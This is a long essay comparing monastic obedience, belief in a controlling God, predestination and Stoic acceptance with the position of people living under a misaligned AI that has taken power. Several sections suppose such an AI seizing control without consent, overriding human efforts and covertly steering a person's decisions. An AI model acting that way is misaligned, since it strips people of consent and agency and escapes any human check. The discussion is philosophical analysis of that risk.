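Benedictines still defend chapter 68, though they disagree about what it asks. The Erie Benedictine sisters' *Assignment of Impossible Tasks* (2024) argues that people are often bad judges of their own limits. It says many people would never have gone to college or begun the project that changed their lives if a parent, teacher or prioress hadn't insisted. The Monastery of Christ in the Desert concedes that monks now find it very hard to accept a crushing order with complete gentleness, but considers doing so central to seeking God as a monk. A commentary on the monastic website Vultus Christi argues that no God-fearing abbot would give such an order, since chapter 64 tells him not to frighten off the weak.

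The sisters value obedience for what it does for the person who obeys. A sister finds that she can do more than she thought, because a superior who knew her saw that she could and set her the task. This depends on the superior judging her well and wanting her to flourish. A superior who set hard tasks at random would sometimes produce the same result, but nobody would have reason to trust such a superior.

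Such testimony is weak evidence of how most people would find a life of obedience. These writers chose the life, got through the novitiate and stayed, and a community commenting on its own Rule has some reason to be favourable. The men who left the Portuguese province might have described obedience differently. Even a large survey of professed monks would miss everyone who had left. Psychologists also study surrender to God as a way of coping with illness or loss, but people in those situations have usually lost control already, whereas a novice gives up control he still has.

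### When religious obedience goes wrong

Alfred Delp, a German Jesuit whom the Nazis hanged in February 1945, wrote in prison that obedience in his own order had degenerated into legal formalism, meaning that people dutifully followed rules without taking personal responsibility. At his 1961 trial for his part in the murder of millions of Jews, Adolf Eichmann spoke of the "obedience of corpses" in his defence. Nies points out that the phrase has a direct parallel in the Jesuit Constitutions, whether Eichmann knew it or not.

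Abuse inside religious communities is a more common danger. In 2021 a report on abuse in the French Catholic Church shocked the country's Catholics. Around the same time, Dysmas de Lassus, superior general of the Carthusians, an order known for its silence, published a book on abuse in religious life, as Devlin recounts in *Wounds in the Body*. The English edition, *Abuses in the Religious Life and the Path to Healing* (2023), discusses manipulative personalities and the abuse of power. Crisis Magazine's *Spiritual Abuse in the Heart of the Church* says the book is not really about sexual abuse. De Lassus uses three conditions from St Francis de Sales to explain what blind obedience should mean, distinguishes silence that gives life from silence that kills, and proposes criteria for healthy contact with the outside world.

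Ignatius's advice shows how a manipulative superior could exploit the vow. A nun who has practised finding reasons in favour of every order will be slow to recognise a bad one. If she objects, her superior can attribute the objection to self-love, which Ignatius told Jesuits to suspect in themselves. She is allowed to refuse a manifestly sinful order, but recognising one requires the judgement she has been trying to give up. Isolation adds to the danger because the bishop and neighbouring abbots in chapter 64 of Benedict's Rule can remove a bad abbot only if they hear about him.

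### Whether AI custody could resemble a vow

A monk who keeps his vow differs in four ways from someone who is merely under another person's power. He agreed to obey after a long trial, he can leave if he must, his abbot lives under the same Rule, and both are trying to reach God. These conditions matter because abbots are fallible. God does not meet all of them, since nobody can leave his power and no rule stands over him. Al-Ghazali's believer accepts God's power because she trusts his compassion and wisdom. People in the custody of a misaligned AI would have neither the monk's protections nor the believer's grounds for trust.

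A Muslim in an AI's custody could still trust in God, and that trust might make custody bearable without her trusting the AI. She might think of the AI as al-Ghazali thought of the pen with which a king signs a pardon. Levering reports in *Providence and Predestination in Al-Ghazali* (2010) that it would be absurd to thank the pen, and in al-Ghazali's view even the king was not the real source of the mercy.

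A superintelligence could follow many of Benedict's procedures, and might do so better than most abbots. It could consult every resident before making a decision, hear out anyone who found a task impossible, and publish a constitution and keep to it for centuries. But an abbot who broke the Rule risked intervention by his bishop and neighbours and, as he believed, the judgement of God. Nobody could hold the AI to its constitution, so the document would only describe how the AI had chosen to behave so far.

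A way out would be harder to provide. The AI could set aside an island and promise never to interfere there, but the islanders would still live there by its permission. A monk who walks out in his old clothes no longer has to obey his abbot. In 1552 Ignatius asked the head of the Portuguese province to dismiss Jesuits who were unwilling to obey, according to *Ignatius on Disobedience*. A man who would not obey went back to ordinary life outside the order, but the AI's residents would have nowhere to go outside its power.

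A misaligned AI could share the residents' goals only by coincidence. It might want the harvest to succeed because it needed healthy people to study, while the residents would want it to succeed because they were hungry. They could work together on the harvest, but this would differ from a monk's obedience, because a monk gives up his will for the sake of something he already wants.

Benedict's novice could choose to join the monastery or leave, but a person who refused the AI's terms would still live under its power, so her answer could affect only how she felt about it. This would be true even if the AI followed Benedict's procedure, giving everyone a year to think and reading them its terms three times. People could instead vote to hand over control before anyone built the AI, though the vote would also bind those who voted against it and everyone born later.

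The townspeople might also consent after the fact. Suppose that twenty years into custody, nearly all of them said they were glad the AI had taken over. Some monks were once in a similar position, because chapter 59 of the Rule allowed parents to offer a young son to a monastery, and he might grow up to love the life. His gratitude would be evidence that the life suited him, but he would still not have chosen it. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient also acts without consent, but she cannot ask, she has good reason to think the patient would agree, and the patient can complain afterwards. An AI that took power from people it could have asked would not have that excuse.

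The residents' approval after twenty years might still justify custody from then on, even if it could not justify the takeover. For it to do so, the AI would have to release anyone who refused, and the approval would have to be the residents' own. Benedict expected habit to turn a monk's fear into love, and habit might do the same for the residents, but the monk had asked for that change when he took his vow and the residents had not. If the AI had instead talked them into contentment, their approval would be weak evidence that custody was good for them.

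## Belief in a controlling God when personal control is lost

Unlike Benedict's novice, most people who lose control over their lives never chose to. They fall ill, lose a job or live through a war. In the late 2000s, the social psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues developed compensatory control theory, an account of why people in that position might turn to God.

According to the theory, people find it very uncomfortable to think that events are random. One protection against that thought is to believe that they have control themselves. A man who blames his heart attack on his diet can change what he eats. If he doubts that he has any control, he can still see the world as orderly by believing that something else is in charge. People may first try to regain control themselves, for example through superstitious rituals, and rely on an institution, a government or God when they can't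 (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*).

If the theory is right, God and the state can partly replace each other, so people who lose faith in one should put more faith in the other. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes a study in which researchers questioned Malaysian university students two weeks before and two weeks after the country's 2008 general election. The researchers expected belief in a controlling God to be stronger while the government's future was uncertain, and reported that it was.

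### Kay's experiments

Kay and four colleagues published the theory's best-known experiments in *God and the Government* (2008). In the first, they asked some participants to describe a pleasant recent event they had no control over, and others to describe one they had controlled completely. Both groups recalled pleasant events so that bad memories could not explain any difference between them. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how feasible it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, was at least partly in control of events in the universe, and how far events followed that entity's plan.

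Those who had recalled an uncontrolled event expressed a stronger belief in a controlling God. The type of memory made no difference for participants who were asked instead about God as a creator. Kay's team concluded that people who felt less in control were drawn specifically to God's control, not just to the comfort of religion.

But the main comparison involved only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated the original effect at about 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a writing task of no more than 100 words. They calculated that an experiment of this size had a 12 to 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size later research suggested. When an experiment this small finds an effect, its estimate of the effect's size is likely to be too high.

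Kay and his colleagues also reported that across 67 nations, people who felt less personal control were more likely to support government control. In another experiment, casting doubt on external systems made people overestimate their own control. *On the belief in God*, a 2008 paper by Kristin Laurin, Kay and David Moscovitch, describes an experiment in which 47 people imagined something that made them anxious. The more anxious people believed more strongly in a controlling God only if the researchers had also lowered their sense of personal control.

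### The replication in two countries

Before running their own experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues combined the results of earlier tests. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, but the results varied so much that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.25 to 0.96. Only one study, a poster, provided compelling evidence by itself, and its graph seemed to show an average belief of about 7.8 on a scale that stopped at 7. A request for the figures received no reply.

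The new experiment was a registered replication, which means the researchers and reviewers agreed on the method and analysis before anyone collected data. Kay was a co-author. The final sample contained 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, who did the same memory task and answered the same two questions about God.

The effect did not appear in either country. Average belief among the Americans was 3.37 for those who recalled an uncontrolled event and 3.20 for those who recalled a controlled one. Among the Dutch, the averages were 2.55 and 2.76, a difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. After taking participants' religiosity into account, the researchers calculated that the American results were about 11 times more likely, and the Dutch results about 5 times more likely, if the task had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

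The task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives, so the experiment was not a clean test of the theory. Participants agreed that they had little control over the events they described, but many of those events were harmless. One American remembered a neighbour secretly paying for dinner. Kay's team had argued in 2008 that researchers might miss the loss of control if they measured it after the questions about God, because believing in God would already have restored the feeling of control. That doesn't explain this result, since belief in God had not increased.

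Michiel van Elk, who co-wrote the replication, had already run seven experiments with Paul Lodder and found no evidence that several methods of lowering people's sense of control worked. A 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies found that such methods had a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.24) on people's preference for order and structure in general, such as their readiness to see patterns. Van Elk and Lodder found an error in the meta-analysis, and their correction for missing studies reduced the figure to about 0.19. Because the meta-analysis covered order and structure in general, even the corrected figure provides little evidence about belief in God in particular.

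The survey part of the replication was more favourable to the theory. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more strongly in a controlling God, with a correlation of −0.14. Among the Dutch, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch may get their sense of order from the welfare state or from science. They also point out that the causation could run the other way among Americans, since people who believe that God controls events have a reason to think they control less themselves.

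The experimental evidence for the theory's claim about God is therefore weak. Briefly reminding people of something they couldn't control does not seem to strengthen their belief in a controlling God. People who lack control for years, because of poverty or illness, may still turn to God for a sense of order. The American survey fits that idea but doesn't show that losing control causes belief.

### Leaving problems to God and working with him

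Believers also differ in what they do once they think God is in control. In *Religion and the Problem-Solving Process* (1988), the American psychologist Kenneth Pargament and his colleagues distinguished three styles of coping. Suppose a woman is badly in debt. With a self-directing style, she thinks God gave her the ability to sort out her finances and expects to do it herself. With a deferring style, she leaves the debt to God and waits. With a collaborative style, she prays about the debt and draws up a budget, and sees God as her partner in both.

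Pargament's team gave questionnaires to about 200 Protestant church members. Those who tended to defer to God scored lower on measures of personal competence, such as self-esteem, while the self-directing and collaborative styles went with higher scores. Later research has generally favoured the collaborative style, especially for people under heavy stress. Deferring may still help when there is nothing useful to do, such as while waiting for a biopsy result. People who see their troubles as divine punishment tend to cope worse.

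Neal Krause, who studied religion and ageing, measured God-mediated control, the belief that a person can solve problems and reach goals by working with God. This belief is close to the collaborative style. In a 2005 study based on a national survey of roughly 1,500 older Americans, those who held it more strongly reported greater life satisfaction, optimism and self-worth, and less anxiety about death. These relationships tended to be stronger among Black respondents than among white respondents.

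The sociologist Scott Schieman has studied the sense of divine control, the belief that God decides the course of one's life. In American survey data he analysed in 2010, 82 per cent of respondents said they depended on God for help and guidance in making decisions, and 61 per cent believed God had determined the direction of their lives. Yet only 32 per cent agreed there was no sense in planning a lot because their fate was in God's hands, so most people who thought God was in charge apparently still saw a point in planning. Richer and better-educated people were less likely to believe in divine control, though the difference was much smaller among people who were very active in their religion. In earlier work on older adults, he and his colleagues found that the link between belief in divine control and distress varied with race and social position.

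None of these surveys can show that the belief improves people's lives. Someone who is already cheerful may find it easier to think of God as a partner, and people who hold the belief may also go to church more often and have more friends there. A woman who stopped trusting God after her child died would appear in a single survey as an unhappy person with little faith, and the survey wouldn't show that the loss had caused both. Still, the link between religion and well-being is fairly reliable. Hoogeveen's dissertation, *To believe or not to believe*, reports several failed replications, but it also reports that religious people tend to rate their own well-being higher.

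### Reminders of God, effort and temptation

Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons looked for a downside to believing that someone else is in control. They reasoned that people who think of God as all-powerful may feel that their own efforts matter less, while people who think of him as all-knowing may behave better because they feel watched. According to Medical Xpress' *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds* (2011), they ran six experiments with a total of 353 students, with an average age of 19.

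In one experiment, engineering students unscrambled sentences, which for some students included religious words such as "divine". They then made as many words as they could from a set of letters, a task they thought would predict their career success. Among students who believed that outside forces could affect a career, those who had seen the religious words did worse. In another experiment, students who wanted to eat healthily ate fewer cookies after reading a passage about God. Laurin, who then taught at Stanford's business school, told the school that even atheists were affected, because everyone knows what the idea of God means.

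The experiments averaged only about 59 students each, and psychologists have since come to doubt many studies that use brief reminders of religion. In 2015 Laurin and two other colleagues reported that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications of that work, with 1,104 participants in total, that found no such effect. The replications did not test the claims about effort and temptation, but they are a reason to be cautious about those claims.

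Even if the findings on effort are correct, they concern what students do minutes after reading a few words. A lifetime of religious practice could have a different effect. Al-Ghazali, for example, thought that people who trust God should still plough their fields.

### Thoughts of God and advice from AI

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported that people who had been thinking about God were more open to an AI's recommendations and relied less on human ones. Their eight experiments, with 2,462 participants, covered choices ranging from food and entertainment to investment funds and dental procedures. They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. They found no support for another possible explanation, that people accept AI because it seems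 mysterious, as God does. They also found a matching pattern in data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers.

Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's atlas of replications lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Moore and colleagues did not attempt the other three experiments and could not say why the results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggested that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. They may be right, but the effect did not appear when other researchers closely followed the original procedure, so it is not yet a sound basis for conclusions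 about believers and AI.

In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 about how often they sought moral advice from chatbots. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. This seemed to be mainly because religious people seek moral advice more often in general, including from people and websites unconnected to religion. They were also somewhat more inclined to see chatbots as moral authorities. Neither a tendency to defer to authority nor a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike independently explained the connection.

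Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots add to other sources of moral guidance instead of replacing them. But Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI may be weakening religion. In their last study, 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction afterwards. The two findings could both be correct if religious people consult chatbots more while AI gradually makes religion less important to society.

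*Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports three studies in which people who felt more powerful were less averse to AI services in areas such as medicine, finance and dating, apparently because they relied less on emotion. One might expect the opposite if people used AI to make up for lost control. However, choosing between a human and an automated financial adviser is very different from wanting an AI to run the world.

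The residents of a town under AI custody would have lost far more control than anyone in these experiments. If the broad idea behind compensatory control is right, many of them might find the AI reassuring simply because it keeps order. A controller does not have to be good to make events seem less random, and the AI's control would be easier to see than God's, since the food would arrive every morning. But the residents would find it hard to cope by working with the AI as a partner, which is the way of coping with God that seems to help believers most. A woman who works with God to pay off her debts thinks that he wants her to succeed and that her own work makes a difference. The AI would decide the most important matters whatever the residents did, so they could only defer to it on those. They could work with it on smaller matters, but without her confidence that it wanted them to succeed.

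### Comfort and meaning

Most of this research is about comfort, which does not depend on whether the comforting belief is true. A man who believes God is guiding his life may feel calmer whether or not God exists. Krause's respondents may have been less afraid of death because of their faith, but this is not evidence about what happens when people die.

A comforting belief can also be true and still not make anyone's life significant. If the captain is on the bridge, a ship's passenger is right to feel safe and can sleep well, but sleeping well is not much of an achievement.

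Comfort can still help people do things that matter. A man who nurses his wife through dementia may keep going for years because he believes God is helping him. On most accounts, those years are meaningful because of the care he gives her, and on a religious account perhaps also because of his relationship with God. His calm makes the care easier to sustain, but few people would think his life less significant if he had given the same care in despair.

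Mother Teresa seems to have lived without this comfort for much of her life. In private letters, published in 2007, she described feeling for decades that God was absent, while she continued praying and running homes for the dying in Calcutta.

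## Predestination, providence and the point of striving

Schieman's surveys suggest that most Americans who think God is in charge of their lives still see a point in planning. Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about whether those two beliefs are compatible. If God or fate has already settled how things will turn out, it is hard to see what a person's own efforts could add.

### The idle argument

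In his dialogue *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), the Roman statesman Cicero reports an argument that effort would be pointless if everything were fated. The argument uses the example of someone who is ill.

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
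4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero noticed that it doesn't depend on fate. If it has always been true that you will recover, or always been true that you won't, the same conclusion seems to follow. So the argument is a problem even for believers who think God knows the future but does not control it.

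Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, needed an answer because the Stoics believed that a rational providence governs everything. Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* reports that he defined fate as "an eternal and unalterable series of circumstances". He answered that fate settles some outcomes by themselves and others together with the acts that bring them about. If fate has set the day of Socrates's death, Socrates will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because fate has settled that he will sleep with one. Similarly, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The translation on the Logic Museum website calls such linked events "condestinate". Recovery from an illness is often linked to treatment in this way, so the first premise is false of any patient who needs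 treatment to recover.

Chrysippus's reply shows that an outcome can be certain and still depend on what someone does. The patient recovers because she called the doctor, and she would have died if she had not.

Carneades, who led the rival Academy in the following century, thought there was a more serious problem. He argued that if everything has earlier causes, all events form a single web and necessity produces every one of them, including the patient's decision to call the doctor, so nothing is in our power. But he was sure that something is in our power, and he concluded that fate does not cause everything.

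Chrysippus had tried to answer this kind of objection by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, the sight of an unguarded purse may start a man thinking about theft, but whether he takes it depends on his character. But on the Stoic view, fate also gave him that character. So even if Chrysippus was right that people's acts make a difference, it doesn't follow that the acts are fully their own.

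### Luther, Calvin and the Ash'arites

Christians faced the same difficulty over salvation. In 1524 the Dutch scholar Erasmus published a defence of free will, by which he meant a person's power to turn towards or away from the things that lead to salvation. He argued that the Bible's commands and promises would make little sense if nobody could respond to them. He still gave God most of the credit. He compared God's help to a father holding up a small child who cannot yet walk, so that the child can get an apple. The child owes the apple to his father, though he also did something to get it. Erasmus also worried that ordinary people would stop trying to live well if preachers told them everything happens by necessity.

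In *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), Martin Luther replied to Erasmus that God foresees and wills everything and that nothing can defeat God's will, so people cannot turn to God by their own power. He compared the human will to a beast of burden that either God or Satan rides, and that cannot choose its rider. He held that God's commands tell people what they ought to do, and that people discover they can't obey by trying to. When Erasmus asked who would then try to reform his life, Luther answered that nobody could reform unaided, and that the Holy Spirit would reform those whom God had chosen.

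Luther added that he would not want free will even if he could have it. If his salvation depended on his own efforts, he would never know whether he had done enough, whereas he could rely on God to keep a promise. He was relieved to be powerless only because he trusted God, who had the power.

John Calvin taught double predestination, most fully in the 1559 edition of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*. According to this doctrine, God decided from eternity to save some people and damn the rest, regardless of how he foresaw they would behave. Critics said that the chosen would then have no reason to behave well. Calvin answered, much as Chrysippus had, that God chose people so that they would live holy lives, which makes the holy life part of what he has destined for them. Calvin argued in the same way about ordinary dangers, saying that God has fixed how long each person will live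 but has also given people foresight and remedies and expects them to use both.

This answers the charge that effort is pointless, but the answer is weaker for those whom God has not chosen. Calvin could say that any of them would be saved if they had faith, but he also held that God gives faith only to those he has chosen. The main complaint against double predestination is therefore that it is unjust.

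Muslim theologians had debated similar questions centuries earlier. The Mu'tazilites held that people create their own acts, since otherwise God would be punishing them for what he had done himself. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari (d. c. 935), who founded the Ash'arite school, replied that God creates every event, including human acts, and that people *acquire* the acts God creates in them. God creates both the trembling of a man with palsy and the wave of a man greeting a friend, but in the second man he also creates a power to act, which accompanies the movement and makes it his. On the usual reading, this power does not produce the movement. Critics have wondered what it adds, and "subtler than al-Ash'ari's acquisition" became a proverbial description of an obscure idea.

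Al-Ghazali, who told believers to plough their fields, was an Ash'arite. Ash'arites thought that ploughing has no power of its own to make wheat grow, but that God regularly creates a harvest after someone ploughs. An Ash'arite farmer therefore has as much practical reason to plough as any other farmer, though it is harder to say in what sense the harvest is his achievement.

### How God and a person could cause the same act

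Other theologians wanted to credit creatures with real causal power without taking any away from God. In their doctrine of non-competing agency, God causes human acts without replacing people as their cause, because God is not one more agent within the world.

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) gave the best-known account of how God and creatures can both cause the same event. He called God the primary cause, who gives everything its existence and its power to act, and sustains both. Fires, animals and people are secondary causes, which use the powers God gives them. Aquinas denied that God and creatures divide the work the way two people carrying a table share its weight. When a fire boils water, the fire causes all of the boiling and God causes all of it too, much as a whole page of writing comes from both the pen and the writer.

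Aquinas applied this to free choice. In his view, God moves each thing in a way that suits its nature, so he moves fire to burn by necessity and people to choose voluntarily. God could produce every effect without help, but in his goodness he gives creatures the dignity of being causes themselves. Aquinas also explained why anyone should pray to a God whose plans never change. He wrote that people pray to obtain what God has decided to give in answer to their prayers, not to alter his plans. Chrysippus made the same argument about calling a doctor.

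The American theologian Kathryn Tanner restated the doctrine in *God and Creation in Christian Theology* (1988), arguing that God and creatures seem to compete only if we define God by contrast with the world. God then becomes one item beside another, and the more he does, the less remains for anyone else to do. On her account, God is too different from creatures to be their rival. Everything they are and do comes directly from him, so a person who has more power of her own has received more from God. Tanner's rules for talking consistently about God are not to describe him as one kind of thing among others and not to set limits on how widely or directly he acts. These rules do not explain how God causes a free choice, so they will not satisfy anyone who doubts that he could.

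Defenders of the doctrine often compare God to an author. Macbeth kills Duncan because he wants the crown and also because Shakespeare wrote the scene, and neither cause accounts for only part of the killing. But the comparison does not help with the question of blame. Nobody accuses Shakespeare of murder because Duncan's death is fictional, whereas a real murder has a real victim even if God is its author.

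The main objection to non-competing agency is that if God causes every act, he causes the wicked ones, which seems to make him the author of sin. Aquinas answered that evil is the absence of something that should be there, and so is not a thing God creates. A man with a crooked leg walks because he has the power to move, but he limps because of the leg. In the same way, God causes whatever is real in a sinful act, and the sinner is responsible for what is wrong with it. But God could have straightened the leg. He also causes everything real about a murderer, including his decision, so it is unclear what the murderer himself contributes. One reply is that God leaves people's choices undetermined. God's control and human freedom would then compete, because God would have to give up some control to make room for freedom.

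### Weber and the evidence on effort

Erasmus's worry was partly psychological, and so is the best-known claim on the other side. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that belief in predestination made people work harder. He granted that the belief logically led to fatalism. But Calvinists badly wanted to know whether God had chosen them, and they came to see success in their work as a sign that he had. Protestants had also learned from Luther to see everyday work as a calling, a task set by God. So they worked hard, spent little and reinvested what they earned, which Weber thought helped modern capitalism develop.

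In *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, Cantoni (2013) tested whether Protestant cities in the Holy Roman Empire grew faster than Catholic ones. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) had allowed each prince to impose his own religion on his subjects, so most people did not choose their church, and it was less likely that enterprising people had become Protestants by choice. Cantoni compared the populations of 272 cities between 1300 and 1900, using population as a measure of prosperity because other records do not cover so many places for so long. Protestant and Catholic cities grew at almost the same rate, and his estimates were precise enough to rule out any sizeable difference.

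Protestants seem to have been richer in late nineteenth-century Prussia. Becker and Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), studied 452 Prussian counties and found that mostly Protestant counties paid 9.1 per cent more income tax per head than mostly Catholic ones. They suggest that literacy was the reason. Luther wanted every town to have schools for boys and for girls so that all children could read the Bible, and literacy later proved useful at work.

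Already prosperous places might have been more likely to turn Protestant. To deal with this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, the town from which Luther's ideas spread. This distance predicted how Protestant a county was but was unrelated to how developed it had been before 1517. They concluded that Protestantism had raised literacy, and that the difference in literacy was large enough to explain practically all of the difference in prosperity.

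Neither study tests what Weber thought predestination did to Calvinists. Most of the Protestants in both were Lutherans, who made up 94 per cent of Prussian Protestants just before the state merged its Protestant churches in 1817. Lutheran churches had officially rejected the idea that God destined anyone for damnation. The size of a city is also a poor measure of how hard its people worked, and according to a comment also titled *Was Weber Wrong?*, the literacy explanation leaves open whether Protestants had a distinctive work ethic. The findings are some evidence against Erasmus's fear, since Lutherans learned that salvation was God's work alone, yet their cities grew about as fast as Catholic ones.

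### Working for a sign

Weber thought Calvinists strove for signs of salvation, which is odd because a sign does not help to save anyone. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people will act to obtain a good sign. They asked 38 students to hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could stand, before and after exercising. Between the two trials, they told some students that people who can bear the cold for longer after exercise tend to live longer, and told the others the opposite. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed went with a long life, although how long they kept an arm in the water could not affect how long they lived.

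Most of the students denied trying to change their result, according to the Stanford University News Service. The few who admitted it were less confident that the test had shown they were healthy. Quattrone and Tversky thought that the others had deceived themselves and knew, at some level, what they were doing. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that many of them tried, but argues that the experiment doesn't require them to have had this hidden knowledge. They could have kept their arms in the water because they wished to be healthy, without realising that this was the reason.

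In a second experiment, 315 students read one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, a student could take her own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect under both.

The cold-water experiment was small, but later research has produced similar results. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought it indicated how good their skin would be in future, but the effort they reported changed in the opposite direction. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told participants that speed at a dot-tracking task was a sign of higher or lower intelligence. They adjusted their speed to look intelligent when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it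 was given as exact figures. A Calvinist worried about salvation has no exact measure of whether they are saved, and so would have plenty of room for this kind of self-deception.

Quattrone and Tversky applied their idea to religion, suggesting that a Calvinist might have a stronger reason to behave well than a Catholic, because one sin could be proof that God had not chosen him, while a Catholic could confess it or make up for it with good deeds. But a few minutes in cold water is very different from a lifetime of hard work. Someone who knew she was working only to look chosen should also find the result less reassuring, as the students who admitted trying did.

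Alaoui and Sandroni (2013), in *Predestination and the Protestant Ethic*, argue that a Calvinist could work for a sign without deceiving herself. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 0.5 chance that she is saved. If she saves little money, her business is equally likely to do well or badly whether or not God has chosen her, so she learns nothing. If she saves and invests a lot, it does well if she is among the chosen and badly if she isn't. Hard work then raises her estimate to 1 or lowers it to 0, with equal chances, and the average stays at

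0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

She has gained information about whether she is saved, which is worth having if she would rather know now than wait until she dies. Her chance of being saved is no higher, and she is no more likely to believe that she is. The model shows that such a life could be rational given those beliefs, but not that Calvinists thought this way.

### When an overseer overrides the result

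Chrysippus's reply requires the outcome to depend on the act. Suppose people living in AI custody build a flood wall. If the AI stayed out of it, the wall would raise the chance of their valley staying dry from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain of 0.4. But 95 per cent of the time the AI overrides the result, deciding whether the valley floods without regard to the wall. If *d* is the difference an act would make without interference, and *r* is the proportion of cases the AI overrides, the act's remaining effect is

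(1 − *r*) × *d* = 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

To keep one more valley dry, people would on average have to build two or three such walls without the AI's interference and fifty with it.

A kinder AI would make the valley safer without making the wall more useful. If it kept the valley dry in 90 per cent of the cases it overrode, the total chance of staying dry would be 0.89 with the wall and 0.87 without it. The residents would be much better off than if the AI had left them alone, but their wall would still raise the chance of staying dry by 0.02.

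As *r* approaches 1, the wall's effect shrinks to zero. The valley will then flood or stay dry whether or not anyone builds a wall, just as Socrates will die on his appointed day whatever he does. The first two premises of the idle argument become true, and Chrysippus can no longer answer it. Building the wall might still be good exercise or bring the neighbours together, but it would be pointless as a way to stop a flood.

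The AI could restore the connection by taking people's efforts into account. If it controlled every flood, but gave valleys with walls a 0.9 chance of staying dry and valleys without them a 0.4 chance, building a wall would raise the chance by 0.5, more than the wall could have achieved by itself. But the wall would help by earning the AI's favour, and if the AI preferred flower beds, the residents would do better to plant those. The AI could also choose to override less, and the wall would then hold back water again for as long as the AI kept to that choice.

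According to Aquinas, God keeps the valley dry by means of the wall, giving the stone its strength and the builders their skill. God causes everything that happens, yet he does not override the wall at all, and *r* is zero. An AI could not act this way, because it would be one agent among others in the world. It would keep the valley dry with its own pumps and dams, and the more water these held back, the less the residents' wall would have to do.

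The AI might avoid this competition by working through people. It could choose what an engineer read and whom she met until she proposed the wall herself, and the wall would then have its full effect of 0.4. Chrysippus would say that the AI had only pushed the cylinder. But the AI would also have shaped the cylinder, by steering her away from a decision she would otherwise have made. A defender of non-competing agency would say that God's part in her decision is different, because without God there would be no engineer and no decision to displace. Anyone unconvinced by this will think that God takes her choice away as surely as the AI does, and then the believer's total dependence is no example of how people could keep their agency under an AI.

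## Stoic acceptance of what one does not control

Chrysippus argued that effort can matter even when fate has settled the outcome. Later Stoics paid more attention to how people should respond to what their efforts can't change. The most influential of them, Epictetus, was born in the 50s CE and spent part of his life as the slave of an official at Nero's court. After gaining his freedom he taught philosophy in Rome, and when the emperor Domitian expelled the philosophers he opened a school in north-western Greece. His pupil Arrian recorded his teaching in the *Discourses*, and the *Handbook* is an abridgement of them.

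### What is up to us

Epictetus starts *The Handbook* by dividing everything into what is in our power and what is not. Opinion, aim, desire and aversion are in our power. Our bodies, property, reputation and public office are not, because other people and events can always interfere with them. Someone who wants only what is in her power will never be disappointed. If she sets her heart on anything else, whoever can give it to her or take it away becomes her master.

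The Stoics counted desire as something we control because of their theory of the mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* explains. When a rope on a dark path looks like a snake, a person can't help having that impression, but she can accept it as true or hold back. The Stoics called this acceptance assent, and thought that every human action follows from assenting to the idea that the action is appropriate. They explained emotions in the same way, and held that an insult upsets a man only because he agrees that it has harmed him.

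But feelings often outlast the judgements behind them. A passenger may be sure that flying is safe and still be terrified. Epictetus accepted that even a wise person may turn pale at a sudden danger, and thought she remained free as long as she did not agree that something bad was happening. He also thought that timid or bad-tempered people could change through repeated practice. So the things he counted as "up to us" include some that may take years of training to change.

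### The dog and the actor

Zeno, who founded the Stoic school, and Chrysippus compared a person to a dog on a lead behind a moving cart. Futility Closet's *Insight* (2026) quotes a version in which the dog can follow willingly or refuse and be pulled along anyway. Cleanthes, who led the school between them, wrote a prayer asking Zeus and Destiny to lead him wherever they had assigned him to go. He promised to follow readily and admitted that he would have to follow even if he didn't want to. The prayer's famous last line, "Fate guides the willing, but drags the unwilling", appears in Seneca's Latin version.

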